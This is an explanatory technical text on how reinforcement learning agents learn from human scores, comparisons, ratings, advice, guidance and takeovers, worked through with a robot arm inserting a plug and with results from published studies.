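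Bowling suits this kind of teaching unusually well because the player has four actions, a throw is over in seconds, and anyone can see how many pins fell. The trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall, so they scored the throw two to four seconds after the action that mattered. Warnell and colleagues had allowed for delays of up to four seconds, and when they tried a distribution that favoured short delays, the agents did worse. They tested no other game, so the result is best read as showing that 15 minutes of scores can train a deep network on a task whose results are quick and easy to judge. Inserting a plug is partly similar, since a jam is visible at once, but a jam caused by a slight misalignment three seconds earlier is harder to trace to the right move.

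### COACH: a score compares the move with the arm's habits

TAMER assumes that the teacher has a fixed opinion of each move. MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption by asking people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The dog behaved accordingly for two episodes. In the third, it took the "alright" route whatever the participant had been told, avoiding the forbidden cells but walking farther than necessary. Participants scored every step on a scale from −50 to 50.

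The first step of the third episode was identical for everyone, but participants scored it differently depending on what the dog had done before. Those who had watched a bad dog gave the step an average of +9.8, those who had watched an alright dog gave it −18.3, and those who had watched a good dog gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a score is close to what reinforcement learning researchers call an *advantage*, the difference between the value of an action and the value of the agent's current behaviour:

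A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the plug is caught on the rim, and pushing harder is worth 0.2, tilting 0.5, and backing off before trying again 0.8. If the arm nearly always pushes harder, V is about 0.2 and tilting has an advantage of +0.3. Once the arm has learned to back off, V is about 0.8 and tilting has an advantage of −0.3. A technician who praises a tilt in the first week and marks it down in the third is consistent in this sense. The advantage of a good move also shrinks towards zero as the arm adopts it, which would explain why trainers gradually stop commenting. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue would also explain this, so they ran the dog experiment.

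That experiment is stronger evidence for the claim that scores depend on the learner's behaviour than for the exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual alright route has an advantage of about zero, yet participants gave it the lowest average score of the three groups. The score should have been lowest, according to the formula, for the dog that had behaved well earlier. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant, so the data don't rule out the formula, but people may also mark a learner down for failing to improve.

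The algorithm that follows from this idea is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It is an actor-critic method that replaces the critic's error, itself an estimate of the advantage, with the person's score f:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy network's weights, α is the learning rate, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that makes action a more likely in state s. A positive score moves the weights in that direction, a negative score moves them in the opposite direction, and no score leaves them unchanged.

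COACH accounts for the trainer's reaction time by applying each score to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues used six steps, or 0.2 seconds, for a robot that made 30 decisions a second. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a 2019 version of COACH for deep networks, used a single step of just over a second. The delay setting depends on the task and the trainer.

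A score can also apply to actions further back in time through an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions. On MacGlashan and colleagues' robot, a score of +1 or −1 used a trace that lost half its strength in about half a second, while a score of +4 used one that took nearly four minutes, so the trainer could use a +4 to approve a whole sequence of actions.

On a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a single feedback score of +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that combined earlier lessons, and it tended to forget what it had learned.

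MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to how TAMER interprets scores. To adapt their example with invented numbers, suppose several quick presses have taught the program to predict a score of 5 for staying still, and it predicts 3 for moving forward. The robot stays still, and the trainer approves with a single +1. TAMER treats this as evidence that the correct score for staying still is 1, so it lowers its prediction. If the prediction falls below 3, the robot starts to move forward, even though the trainer praised it for staying still. In COACH, any positive score makes the action more likely.

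The only trainer in the robot study was one of the paper's authors, who knew which strategies COACH was designed to exploit. The study shows that COACH can work on a real robot with a fast camera loop, but it provides little evidence of how well an ordinary technician would do.

COACH provably converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the scores really are advantages. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence under advantage feedback for a variant called E-COACH. The proof relies on advantages averaging to zero under the agent's current policy, so the scores for later actions that the trace also applies to earlier ones cancel out on average.

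Reading scores this way causes a problem when the program reuses old ones. A +1 from the first week rated a move relative to how the arm behaved that week. If the program draws that score from a replay buffer a month later, the score may reward a tilt that the technician would now mark down.

### Policy shaping: a score as an unreliable label

Griffith and colleagues (2013) read a score as a plain statement that the action was right or wrong, and allowed for mistakes. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that the teacher labels an action correctly with probability C. It counts the approvals of action a in state s, subtracts the disapprovals to get Δ, and computes the probability that the action is right:

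P(a is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. Suppose the arm must choose between tilting and pushing, and the technician is right 80% of the time. Each approval of tilting multiplies the odds that tilting is correct by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Two net approvals make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the technician were right 60% of the time, the same two approvals would give a probability of only 69%, and if the technician were right half the time, the odds would stay even.

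The program then multiplies this probability by the probability that the agent's own experience gives the action, and rescales so that the probabilities of all the actions add up to one. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017), which builds on Griffith and colleagues' method, writes the combination as

P(a) = P_q(a) P_c(a) / Σ P_q(a′) P_c(a′)

where P_q comes from the agent's Q-values, P_c comes from the critique, and the sum runs over all actions a′. If the arm's own experience favours pushing by 70% to 30%, the technician's two approvals raise the probability of tilting to 87%. If the arm has since learned from many insertions that pushing is better, and favours it by 99% to 1%, the approvals raise the probability of tilting only to about 14%. Human influence fades as the agent's own evidence builds up, and no engineer has to choose a rate of decay.

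Repeated praise can't create a loop here, because the program never adds it to the return, but it can create false confidence. The formula treats every label as an independent judgement, so ten approvals from a technician who is right 80% of the time produce odds of about a million to one. Those odds are meaningless if she approved ten times because of the same misunderstanding.

The dog experiment raises a different problem for Advise. If the teacher approves of a tilt twice in the first week and disapproves of it twice in the third, Δ returns to zero, and Advise neither favours nor discourages tilting. MacGlashan and colleagues list Advise among the methods that wrongly assume a teacher's labels don't depend on the learner's current behaviour.

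The original evidence for Advise came from simulated teachers. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the results as promising because Advise outperformed methods that turned critique into reward, but it calls for tests with human users. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Cederborg and others that had already validated the method with human trainers.

Algorithms interpret human scores differently, but researchers have largely abandoned the original interpretation of scores as ordinary rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes recognizing this distinction between human feedback and ordinary rewards as the main theoretical contribution of this research. In the paper's classification, TAMER replaces the task reward with predicted human scores, while COACH and policy shaping use feedback to guide the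 policy rather than as a reward.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

All of these methods require the technician to watch the arm live and react within seconds. With comparisons, she can watch two short recordings whenever it suits her and pick the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such choices to train a *reward model*, a neural network r̂(s, a) that assigns a reward to every step. The agent then learns from that reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

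The link between rewards and choices is the *Bradley-Terry* model. If R̂(A) and R̂(B) are the sums of the predicted rewards over clips A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R̂(A)) / (exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B)))

This is the formula for reward-rational choice with two options and β set to 1. If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for one clip and 1 for the other, the formula gives a 73% probability that the technician will prefer the first.

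Training adjusts the network to make her choices more probable. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave her choice. If she picks the first clip, which the model gave a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31, and the correction raises that clip's total and lowers the other's with a strength of 0.27 (one minus 0.73). If she picks the second, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is reversed, with a strength of 0.73. The model therefore learns most from choices to which it gave a low probability.

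The reward model has to use what the rejected clips have in common to infer which moments decided the teacher's choices. If she keeps rejecting clips in which the wrist force rises while the plug stays still, the model can reduce its error by giving those moments a low reward.

Training repeats a cycle in which the agent acts, the program picks pairs of clips, the person compares them, the reward model updates, and the agent continues to learn from the updated reward. Christiano and colleagues reported that people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The agent still needed a lot of practice between comparisons. Warnell and colleagues put it at around 10 million simulated time steps, compared with a few thousand for Deep TAMER. For the plug, that much practice is acceptable in a simulator but impractical on a bench, where 10 million steps at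 ten per second would take more than 11 days of uninterrupted movement.

Comparisons also leave part of the reward undetermined. If the two clips are equally long, adding 0.05 to the reward of every step raises both totals by the same amount, so the predicted preference doesn't change and more comparisons can't expose the error. But the arm's episodes end when the plug seats, so with an extra 0.05 per step, the arm would again earn more by hovering than by inserting the plug. One way to avoid this is to run every training episode for the same number of steps, whether or not the plug has gone in.

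PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm by Lee, Smith and Abbeel, reduces the amount of practice and feedback an agent needs in two ways. First, the agent explores on its own before asking for any comparisons, seeking out as wide a variety of states as it can. Without this phase, the technician's first clips might all show an arm twitching in mid-air, and she would have no reason to prefer one to another. Second, PEBBLE learns off-policy from a replay buffer. Because the rewards stored there come from an earlier version of the reward model, the program recalculates them all whenever the model changes. If the technician's latest choices reveal that she dislikes scraping the rim, old recordings of scraping become examples of what to avoid.

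### Learning a reward from ratings

Comparison has become the best-known way to learn a reward from people, partly because developers use it to train large language models. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) argue that it wastes the rater's time. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information and doesn't show how much better the preferred clip was. If the arm jams the plug in both clips, the technician can call them equal but can't report that both are bad. She can do that with a rating such as "bad", "okay" or "good", and she has to watch only one clip to give it.

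Christiano and colleagues' loss needs pairs, so ratings require a different one. White and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, rescaled each clip's predicted return Ĝ to lie between 0 and 1 and divided that range into classes with boundaries B₀, B₁ and so on. The probability of class i is

P(i) = exp(−k(Ĝ − Bᵢ)(Ĝ − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σ exp(−k(Ĝ − Bⱼ)(Ĝ − Bⱼ₊₁))

where the sum runs over all classes j, and k controls how sharply the classes separate. The product (Ĝ − Bᵢ)(Ĝ − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative only when the return lies between the two boundaries of class i, so that class gets the highest probability. With three equal classes and k at 10, a clip with a predicted return of 0.5 has a 60% chance of an "okay".

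The product is lowest at the midpoint between the boundaries, so training pulls every clip in a class towards the same return. If the technician rates both a flawless insertion and a barely good enough one as "good", this loss pushes the model to predict the same return for both. Someone also has to choose the boundaries, and Kharyal and colleagues found that performance drops when the number of classes is badly chosen.

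Their own method, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), uses only the order of the classes. In each training step, the program takes one clip from every class, predicts the return of each, and ranks the clips from lowest to highest, starting from 0. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating:

loss = (1/n) Σ (rank(τᵢ) − rating(τᵢ))²

where n is the number of classes and τᵢ is the clip taken from class i. Suppose the technician rated three insertions 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The first and third are each one place off, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Once the model puts them in the right order, the loss is zero, however large or small the gaps between the returns. A flawless insertion can therefore keep a higher value than a passable one with the same rating.

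A neural network learns by following gradual changes in the loss. Exact ranks would provide none, because a rank stays the same under small changes in the predicted returns and then jumps by a whole place. R4 therefore uses *soft ranks*, which vary smoothly. For example, predicted returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have exact ranks of 1, 0 and 2, and Kharyal and colleagues give them soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

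They prove that R4's loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions that put every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower one. The person's true reward function is always among them, which the earlier loss does not guarantee. The proof assumes that raters make no mistakes and that the network can represent the true reward.

Most of the experiments met the first of these conditions because the program generated the ratings from the task's real reward. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with White and colleagues' method, PEBBLE and two other comparison methods on six simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. R4 learned significantly faster than all four in three of the tasks and reached higher final returns in four. Every method received the same number of labels, which gave the comparison methods an advantage in viewing time because a comparison requires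 watching two clips and a rating only one. In a small study with human raters, R4 also outperformed the earlier rating method.

R4 can also change its classes during training. Early on, when nearly every attempt is poor, it uses several classes for poor clips, so that the technician can distinguish a plug that reached the rim from one that never came near it. As better attempts appear, R4 merges the lower classes and adds new ones at the top. Kharyal and colleagues relate this to *response shift*, the tendency of people to change their internal standards over time. MacGlashan and colleagues found the same behaviour in their dog trainers. COACH builds it into the meaning of each score, while R4 adjusts the scale. But merging classes can't correct an outdated rating. If the technician called an insertion "good" in the first week and would call it "poor" now, the old label still trains the model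 to rank it near the top.

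## Learning from advice and guidance given before the agent acts

If the plug catches on the right side of the rim and only a tilt to the left will free it, a technician who can only give scores has to wait until the arm happens to tilt left. A technician who can also give advice or guidance can tell the arm to tilt left or make it more likely to try that tilt.

### When the teacher names the action

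Suppose she says "tilt left" as the plug catches. The simplest way to use this takes four steps:

1. The program carries out the tilt instead of the move that the arm's policy had picked.
2. The simulator returns the next state and a reward, which is 0 because the plug hasn't seated yet.
3. The program stores the state, the tilt, the reward and the next state in the replay buffer, like any other step.
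4. The learning algorithm samples the buffer and corrects its Q-values as usual.

Najar and Chetouani call this *decision biasing*. Her advice changes the experience that the arm collects, but not the goal it learns to pursue.

If the technician correctly names all six moves in the earlier example, the plug seats on the first attempt, whereas choosing at random took about three million attempts. The algorithm then replays those six steps many times. The Q of the final push approaches 1, the Q of the move before it 0.99, and the Q of the first move about 0.95. The arm can now repeat the insertion from that starting position without her. If she wrongly suggests a tilt that jams the plug, the stored steps lead to no reward, the Q of the tilt stays at zero, and the mistake has wasted one attempt.

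This works best with an off-policy algorithm. SARSA would base the value of each move on the advised moves that followed it, so its estimates would be too high for an arm that later has to act without advice.

A program can also blend the agent's action with the teacher's. Najar and Chetouani describe a 2004 system by Rosenstein and others in which the robot carried out a weighted average of the two. If the arm's own action is to tilt 1° right, the technician says 3° left and both have equal weight, the arm tilts 1° left. The system also moved the robot's policy towards the teacher's action, so bad advice affected the policy directly.

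### Paying the arm to obey

An engineer could instead reward the arm for following advice, as Clouse and Utgoff did in a 1992 system that Najar and Chetouani cite, but this changes the goal. Suppose the technician advises the arm at every step, and it gets a bonus of 0.1 whenever it does as she says. An arm that always obeys and seats the plug in 20 steps has a return of about 2.6. Undoing her moves would earn nothing without the bonus. With it, an arm that obeys on one step and undoes the move on the next, so that she has to repeat her advice, can collect a bonus every other step for the whole episode. Its return is about 4.4, so the algorithm will learn to keep undoing her moves.

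The bonus also rewards the arm for following bad advice. If tilting left jams the plug, the arm still earns 0.1 for tilting left whenever she recommends it.

### Reusing advice

The arm takes ten steps a second, or 36,000 an hour, which is too many for anyone to advise it on them all. Researchers therefore give the agent an *advice budget*, a fixed number of times it can ask for advice. To make the budget last longer, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021) trained a second neural network to predict the teacher's advice in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

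The second network learns from pairs of states and advice, and the agent uses it once the budget has run out. Its predictions are only useful in states like those it trained on. To check whether a state is familiar, the program runs it through the network 100 times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time. The predictions vary more in unfamiliar states, so the agent follows the predicted advice only if the variation is below a threshold. İlhan and colleagues allowed this in only half the episodes, and only on steps where the agent would otherwise have explored.

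They tested the method on three Atari games: Enduro (a car race), Freeway (crossing a busy road) and Pong. The teacher was another program that had already trained for 10 million steps. Each student trained for 3 million steps and could receive up to 10,000 pieces of advice, enough for about 0.3% of its steps. It asked for advice at every step until it reached that limit.

| Game | Final score without advice | With advice, no reuse | With advice and reuse | Share of reused advice that matched the teacher's |
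|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 | 54% |
| Freeway | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 85% |
| Pong | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 68% |

Reusing advice made a large difference in Pong and a small one in Freeway. In Enduro, it sped up learning but hardly changed the final score. It helped there even though almost half the reused advice was wrong, probably because that advice replaced random moves, which would have been wrong more often. These results are averages of three runs with a teacher that never got tired or pressed the wrong button.

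A human teacher's mistakes could spread further. The familiarity test only checks whether the network has seen similar states, so it wouldn't filter out bad advice. If the technician always says "push" when a burr catches the plug, the network will predict "push" with high confidence at every burr. In Pong, the agents reused each piece of advice about seven times on average. At that rate, the arm would repeat each mistake about seven times. Its Q-values would still reflect the poor results, but it would have wasted much of its exploration on them.

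A follow-up by the same researchers, *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021), raised the advice budget to 25,000 in 5 million steps, added two games, and let agents keep reusing advice after most of their random exploration had ended. The results were less consistent. In the game Q\*bert, agents without advice scored 3,155, while agents that used the whole budget early and reused none of the advice scored only 2,278, even though their teacher was competent. The first reuse method raised the score only to 2,435, but the extended one reached 3,814. In Pong, agents that asked at random moments and reused nothing scored 11.5, about the same as the extended method's 11.8 and better than the first method's 9.4. Simply spreading out the requests may therefore provide some of the benefit of reuse.

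In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) had the agent ask for advice when its own value estimates were uncertain and reuse advice when its model of the teacher was confident. To their surprise, this did no better than existing reuse methods.

### Guidance that leaves the choice to the arm

A teacher who doesn't know the right move can still narrow the search. The following figures for the six-move example assume that the arm picks at random among the remaining moves, that the right move is always one of them, and that each attempt takes 20 seconds.

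| Guidance | Average attempts before the first success | Time on the bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,985,984 | Nearly 2 years |
| Rule out six of the twelve moves at each step | 46,656 | 11 days |
| Set a subgoal after the third move | 3,456 | 19 hours |
| Offer a list of three moves at each step | 729 | 4 hours |

#### Ruling out actions

*Action pruning* requires the technician to know which moves are harmful. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) put a program between the agent and its environment. When the arm proposes a forbidden move, the program blocks it and returns the same state with a penalty, so the arm learns to stop proposing it. The program works with any learning algorithm and needs no access to the agent's code.

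Abel and colleagues also worked out how much a teacher has to know to do this safely. If her estimate of every action's value is within β of the truth, she should forbid only the actions she rates more than 2β below the one she rates highest. This rule never forbids the best action, because she can rate it at most β too low and another action at most β too high, which puts it at most 2β behind. An allowed action can still be up to 4β worse than the best, because the 2β margin and the two errors of β add up.

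Suppose, as before, that backing off is worth 0.8, tilting 0.5 and pushing harder 0.2. If β is 0.1 and the technician rates them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, she forbids only pushing. But if she knows less than she thinks and rates them 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the same margin leads her to forbid backing off, the best move, as well. Experience would normally expose bad advice, but the arm cannot discover this mistake however long it practises, because the program never lets it back off. The penalties also fill the replay buffer with records that show backing off as disastrous, and those records remain after she lifts the ban.

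The limit of 4β holds for a single action. Abel and colleagues also state it for the value of the agent's whole policy, but that doesn't follow, because the losses add up when an agent makes a slightly bad choice at every step.

Pruning was tested on two simple problems. In one, a taxi had to carry a passenger across a 10 × 10 grid, and a program blocked drop-offs anywhere but the destination. Both learning algorithms earned more reward with the ban, and one solved the task after a small number of episodes. The other problem was a game like Pong with a speed limit and a heavy penalty for breaking it. Across 400,000 actions, the total return of an agent without the block was about five times worse, though by the end it played almost as well as the protected agent. These tests show that good bans can help, but they don't measure how often people's bans are good, because a program did all the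 blocking and its rules were correct.

#### Offering a short list

The case for letting people narrow an agent's choices came from watching them teach. In their first user study, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, saw trainers use the reward button to steer the robot. Similarly, a technician might press +1 while the arm pauses beside the socket, meaning "go in there", but the algorithm would reinforce the pause instead.

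Thomaz and Breazeal then modified the robot so that people could give guidance separately from reward, and the robot used this guidance to narrow its choice of actions at that moment. In a second user study, its learning improved significantly on several measures. Having fewer actions to search may have helped, as may the fact that people no longer had to steer with the reward signal, which brought their scores closer to what the algorithm assumed. An earlier paper by Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) also drew on the first study to propose making the learner's behaviour easier for its teacher to read and making the learner responsive to errors. In later work they added a button just for encouragement, and people then used the reward signal less for that purpose.

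The technician has to be fairly sure that the right move is on a short list before she offers it. If she leaves that move off, the arm can't succeed while it follows the list, and the search time in the table becomes infinite. But unlike a ban, which stays in force, a list covers only one moment, so the arm can recover as soon as she offers a better list or none.

#### Setting subgoals

With a subgoal, the teacher specifies where the arm should go, and the agent works out the moves. Najar and Chetouani call this a high-level instruction and compare it to an *option*, which in reinforcement learning means a course of action that runs over several steps.

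Suppose the technician tells the arm to line the plug up with the socket before it pushes. The program trains one policy with a reward for reaching that position. A second policy then takes over and earns the usual reward for seating the plug. If lining up takes three of the six moves, each policy has to find one sequence among 1,728 (12³), so the arm needs about 3,456 attempts in all. The technician's instruction makes the search almost a thousand times shorter, even though it doesn't name any of the moves.

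The teacher has to know the stages of the task. Suppose she defines "in line" as exactly vertical, but the socket slants by two degrees. The first policy will learn to reach vertical and will appear to work perfectly. The second will start every attempt two degrees off and have to undo part of the first one's work. If the program requires the arm to reach the subgoal, the arm can't learn the more direct route, however much it practises.

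### "More to the left"

When an action can vary by any amount, the technician may see that the arm should tilt further left but not know whether by one degree or four. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) built a training method around *relative cues*, which give the direction of a change but not its size. The person gives each cue in response to an action, so it counts as a correction here, but the method turns the cues into guidance for later actions.

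The program first collects cues on random actions in many states. A neural network φ(s, a) learns to predict a small step in the direction the person would give, or no step if the action is already right. During reinforcement learning, the program passes the agent's proposed action through this network again and again:

a ← a + φ(s, a)

It stops when the steps become tiny or reach a maximum number. If the arm proposes a tilt of 6° to the right but the best tilt is 2° to the left, four steps of 2° correct it. The arm then carries out the corrected tilt, and the result goes into the replay buffer. Schiavi and colleagues made these corrections in every second episode, so that the agent also explored on its own, and stopped making them after a set number of episodes.

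They compared cues with other signals on two simulated tasks. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 cues reduced the training that the agent needed by about a third, and right-or-wrong scores took five times as many labels for the same reduction. The other task was to walk a four-legged robot to a goal without collisions, which reinforcement learning alone failed to learn because the reward came only at the end. There, 350 to 500 cues were enough. Scores took almost ten times as many labels, while demonstrations took only 50 to 100. That task may make demonstrations look more effective than they usually are, since a simple rule of heading for the goal did about equally well.

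Programs supplied the labels in those comparisons. For a final test, Schiavi and colleagues labelled 500 actions themselves in under 40 minutes by choosing between "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "already optimal". A real robot used the resulting policy to get through several obstacle courses with minor scrapes. The researchers report no success rate for these runs, and they knew how the method worked, so the test is better evidence of how long labelling takes than of how well an ordinary technician would do it.

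A cue shows which way to adjust the current action, so it may lead the agent to a nearby good action instead of the best one. If a robot is already veering slightly left of an obstacle, the cue "more to the left" will take it safely past, even if the route on the right is shorter. The robot can still find the shorter route by itself because the method leaves the task reward unchanged and guides only every second episode.

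### Instructions in words

Before a program can use a spoken or written instruction, it has to turn the words into an action, a rule or a subgoal. Najar and Chetouani describe three ways it can learn to do this. Engineers can train it on sentences paired with commands, or on sentences paired with recordings of the task. It can also try interpretations and keep those that earn reward, as a 2009 system by Branavan and others did with written instructions for using software.

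In a 2004 system by Kuhlmann and others, a parser turned restricted English into if-then rules. When a rule applied, a separate unit added a fixed amount to the value of a recommended action or lowered the value of a discouraged one. The technician could tell such a system, "If the wrist force is high and the plug isn't moving, back off." One sentence would cover every jam, but a wrong rule would skew the arm's choices in every state that fits the description.

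Spoken corrections have also worked on recent robots. Schiavi and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Shi and others that adjusts a robot's behaviour when someone tells it to tilt its hand more to the left. However, its policy copies demonstrations and uses the corrections only while running, so the result doesn't show that spoken cues would speed up reinforcement learning.

People also hedge, and most advice-taking programs have no way to represent "I'm not sure". Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, represent an opinion by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b that an action is good, disbelief d, and uncertainty u. They convert it to a probability with

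P = b + a·u

where a is the *base rate*, the probability in the absence of any opinion. For the arm's twelve moves, the base rate would be 1/12, or about 8%. If the technician thinks that tilting left is probably right (b = 0.6, d = 0.1, u = 0.3), the probability is about 63%. If she has no idea, u is 1 and the probability stays at 8%. A program that recorded "no idea" as 50% would treat her ignorance as a strong recommendation.

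The program then combines these probabilities with the agent's policy. Dagenais and David tested this on a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes, with both programs and people as advisers. They set the uncertainty of each opinion based on the adviser's distance from the square it described. They found that even uncertain opinions led to higher rewards and more efficient exploration.

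## Learning from takeovers, demonstrations and blocked actions

A technician who can't say what the right move is can often make it herself. She can steer the robot arm through a whole insertion, take the controls for a second when something goes wrong, or veto a single move. The program then has actions and their results to learn from, but it still needs a rule for interpreting them. It could treat seven steps of steering as seven examples to copy, as evidence about which actions earn reward, or as a sign that the arm had just made a mistake.

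### Why demonstrations leave gaps

*Behavioural cloning* trains a network on demonstrations to predict the teacher's action in each state. It needs no reward or trial and error, but like any method that learns only from a fixed record, it is prone to distribution shift. If the cloned policy drifts half a millimetre off the smooth path the technician showed, her examples give it less guidance for its next move, and a mistake takes it further from them. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites the standard result that the loss from such errors can grow with the square of the episode's length.

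An example shows why the time spent off track can grow with the square of the episode length. Suppose the cloned policy makes one error per thousand steps and never recovers from it. On average, it spends about 19 steps of a 200-step episode off track, and about 71 steps of a 400-step episode, nearly four times as many. If it recovered within five steps of each error, it would spend about one step off track in the short episode and two in the long one.

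DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects examples of such recoveries by letting the learner make its own mistakes:

1. The program trains a policy on the demonstrations.
2. The arm runs that policy, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The technician goes through those states and gives the action she would have taken in each.
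4. The program adds her answers to the data, trains on everything, and returns to the second step.

The data now include states where the arm has drifted and the moves that bring it back. Luo and colleagues explain that the loss then grows in proportion to the episode's length instead of its square. However, the third step is awkward with a robot, because the technician would have to look at up to 200 recorded states and choose a one-millimetre move for each, without feeling the plug or seeing the effect of the last move she chose.

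HG-DAgger, a 2019 method by Kelly and others, lets a human teacher correct a policy by taking control. The "HG" stands for "human-gated", because the person decides when to step in. A teacher training a robot arm, for example, watches it, takes over when it gets into trouble, steers it out and hands back control. The program adds the states and actions recorded while she was in control to its training data and retrains the policy to copy what she did.

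### Copying a takeover

In an illustrative takeover, the plug catches on the right side of the rim at step 90, and the arm pushes harder for three steps. At step 93 it is about to push again when the technician takes the controls. She backs off, tilts left, lines up the plug and hands back control at step 100. The arm seats the plug at step 105.

HG-DAgger gains seven training examples from this, one for each step from 93 to 99. It leaves out the three pushes and the fourth that she prevented, so its data don't show that pushing was a mistake. It also treats all seven of her actions as close to the best available. If she spent the first three finding out which way the controls moved the arm, the policy will learn to make the same fumbling movements at the rim.

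In *ROVE* (2026), by a team from XPENG Robotics and three universities, operators wore a VR headset and used motion capture to take over a humanoid robot's whole body and hands, usually when it was close to failing. Even skilled operators began their takeovers by hesitating, pulling the hand back or adjusting to the robot's pose. When the researchers used HG-DAgger on these takeovers, the robot did worse on both test tasks than it had with demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated.

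The ROVE method splits each takeover into an adaptation stage, in which the operator gets used to the robot, and a recovery stage, in which the task moves forward. Every step subtracts 1 point, and a failed attempt or the end of the adaptation stage subtracts 500. A network learns to predict the return from each state, with a loss that gives more weight to outcomes that beat its prediction. For example, if half the recordings from a jam lead to a return of 0.2 and half to 0.8, the ordinary average is 0.5. If outcomes above the prediction count nine times as much as those below it, the estimate is 0.74, which is closer to what a competent recovery achieves. ROVE labels the 30% of action sequences that most exceed these estimates as good, and trains the policy to tell good actions from the rest.

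Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard (20 trials) and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster (30 trials). *ROVE* also reports that success was 30 percentage points lower when the penalty came at the start of the takeover instead of after the adaptation stage. But that version also used a longer lookahead to estimate values, and this change alone lowered success by 15 points. The penalty's timing therefore accounts for the other 15 points, or three trials out of 20.

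### Storing a takeover as experience

An off-policy algorithm can store the technician's steps in its replay buffer and learn their value from the reward. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI* (2023), an early large test with people, Wu, Huang and colleagues had 40 participants take over from an agent that was learning to drive. Their method, Hug-DRL, used the participants' actions to train both the actor and the critic. They reported that the agent learned faster and drove better, and that participants did not need particular expertise.

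*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, the best-known system of this kind for robot arms, which is trained directly on real hardware. To set up a task, a person steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples supplies the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The person also gives 20 to 30 full demonstrations. The robot then practises, and the person takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or seems about to fail.

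The program keeps two buffers, one for demonstrations and one for practice, and draws half of every training batch from each. The technician's seven steps go into both. The arm's own steps, including the three pushes, go only into the practice buffer. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the practice buffer 50,000, the program samples each of her steps about 26 times as often as one of the arm's.

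The critic then learns that backing off at step 93 led to a reward 12 steps later, which gives that action a value of about 0.89 with γ at 0.99. If the arm later finds that a tilt alone seats the plug in six steps, the tilt has a value of 0.94 and the arm will learn to tilt instead. So the technician needs to be good enough to reach a reward, but the arm can end up better than she is.

Luo and colleagues tested each trained policy 100 times, and every attempt succeeded. For most tasks, they compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. For whipping and flipping, where a person can't usefully take over mid-movement, they compared it with plain cloning on 50 and 200 demonstrations.

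| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success of imitation | Time per attempt, imitation (s) | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
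| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit a car dashboard (two arms) | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Hand over an object (two arms) | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
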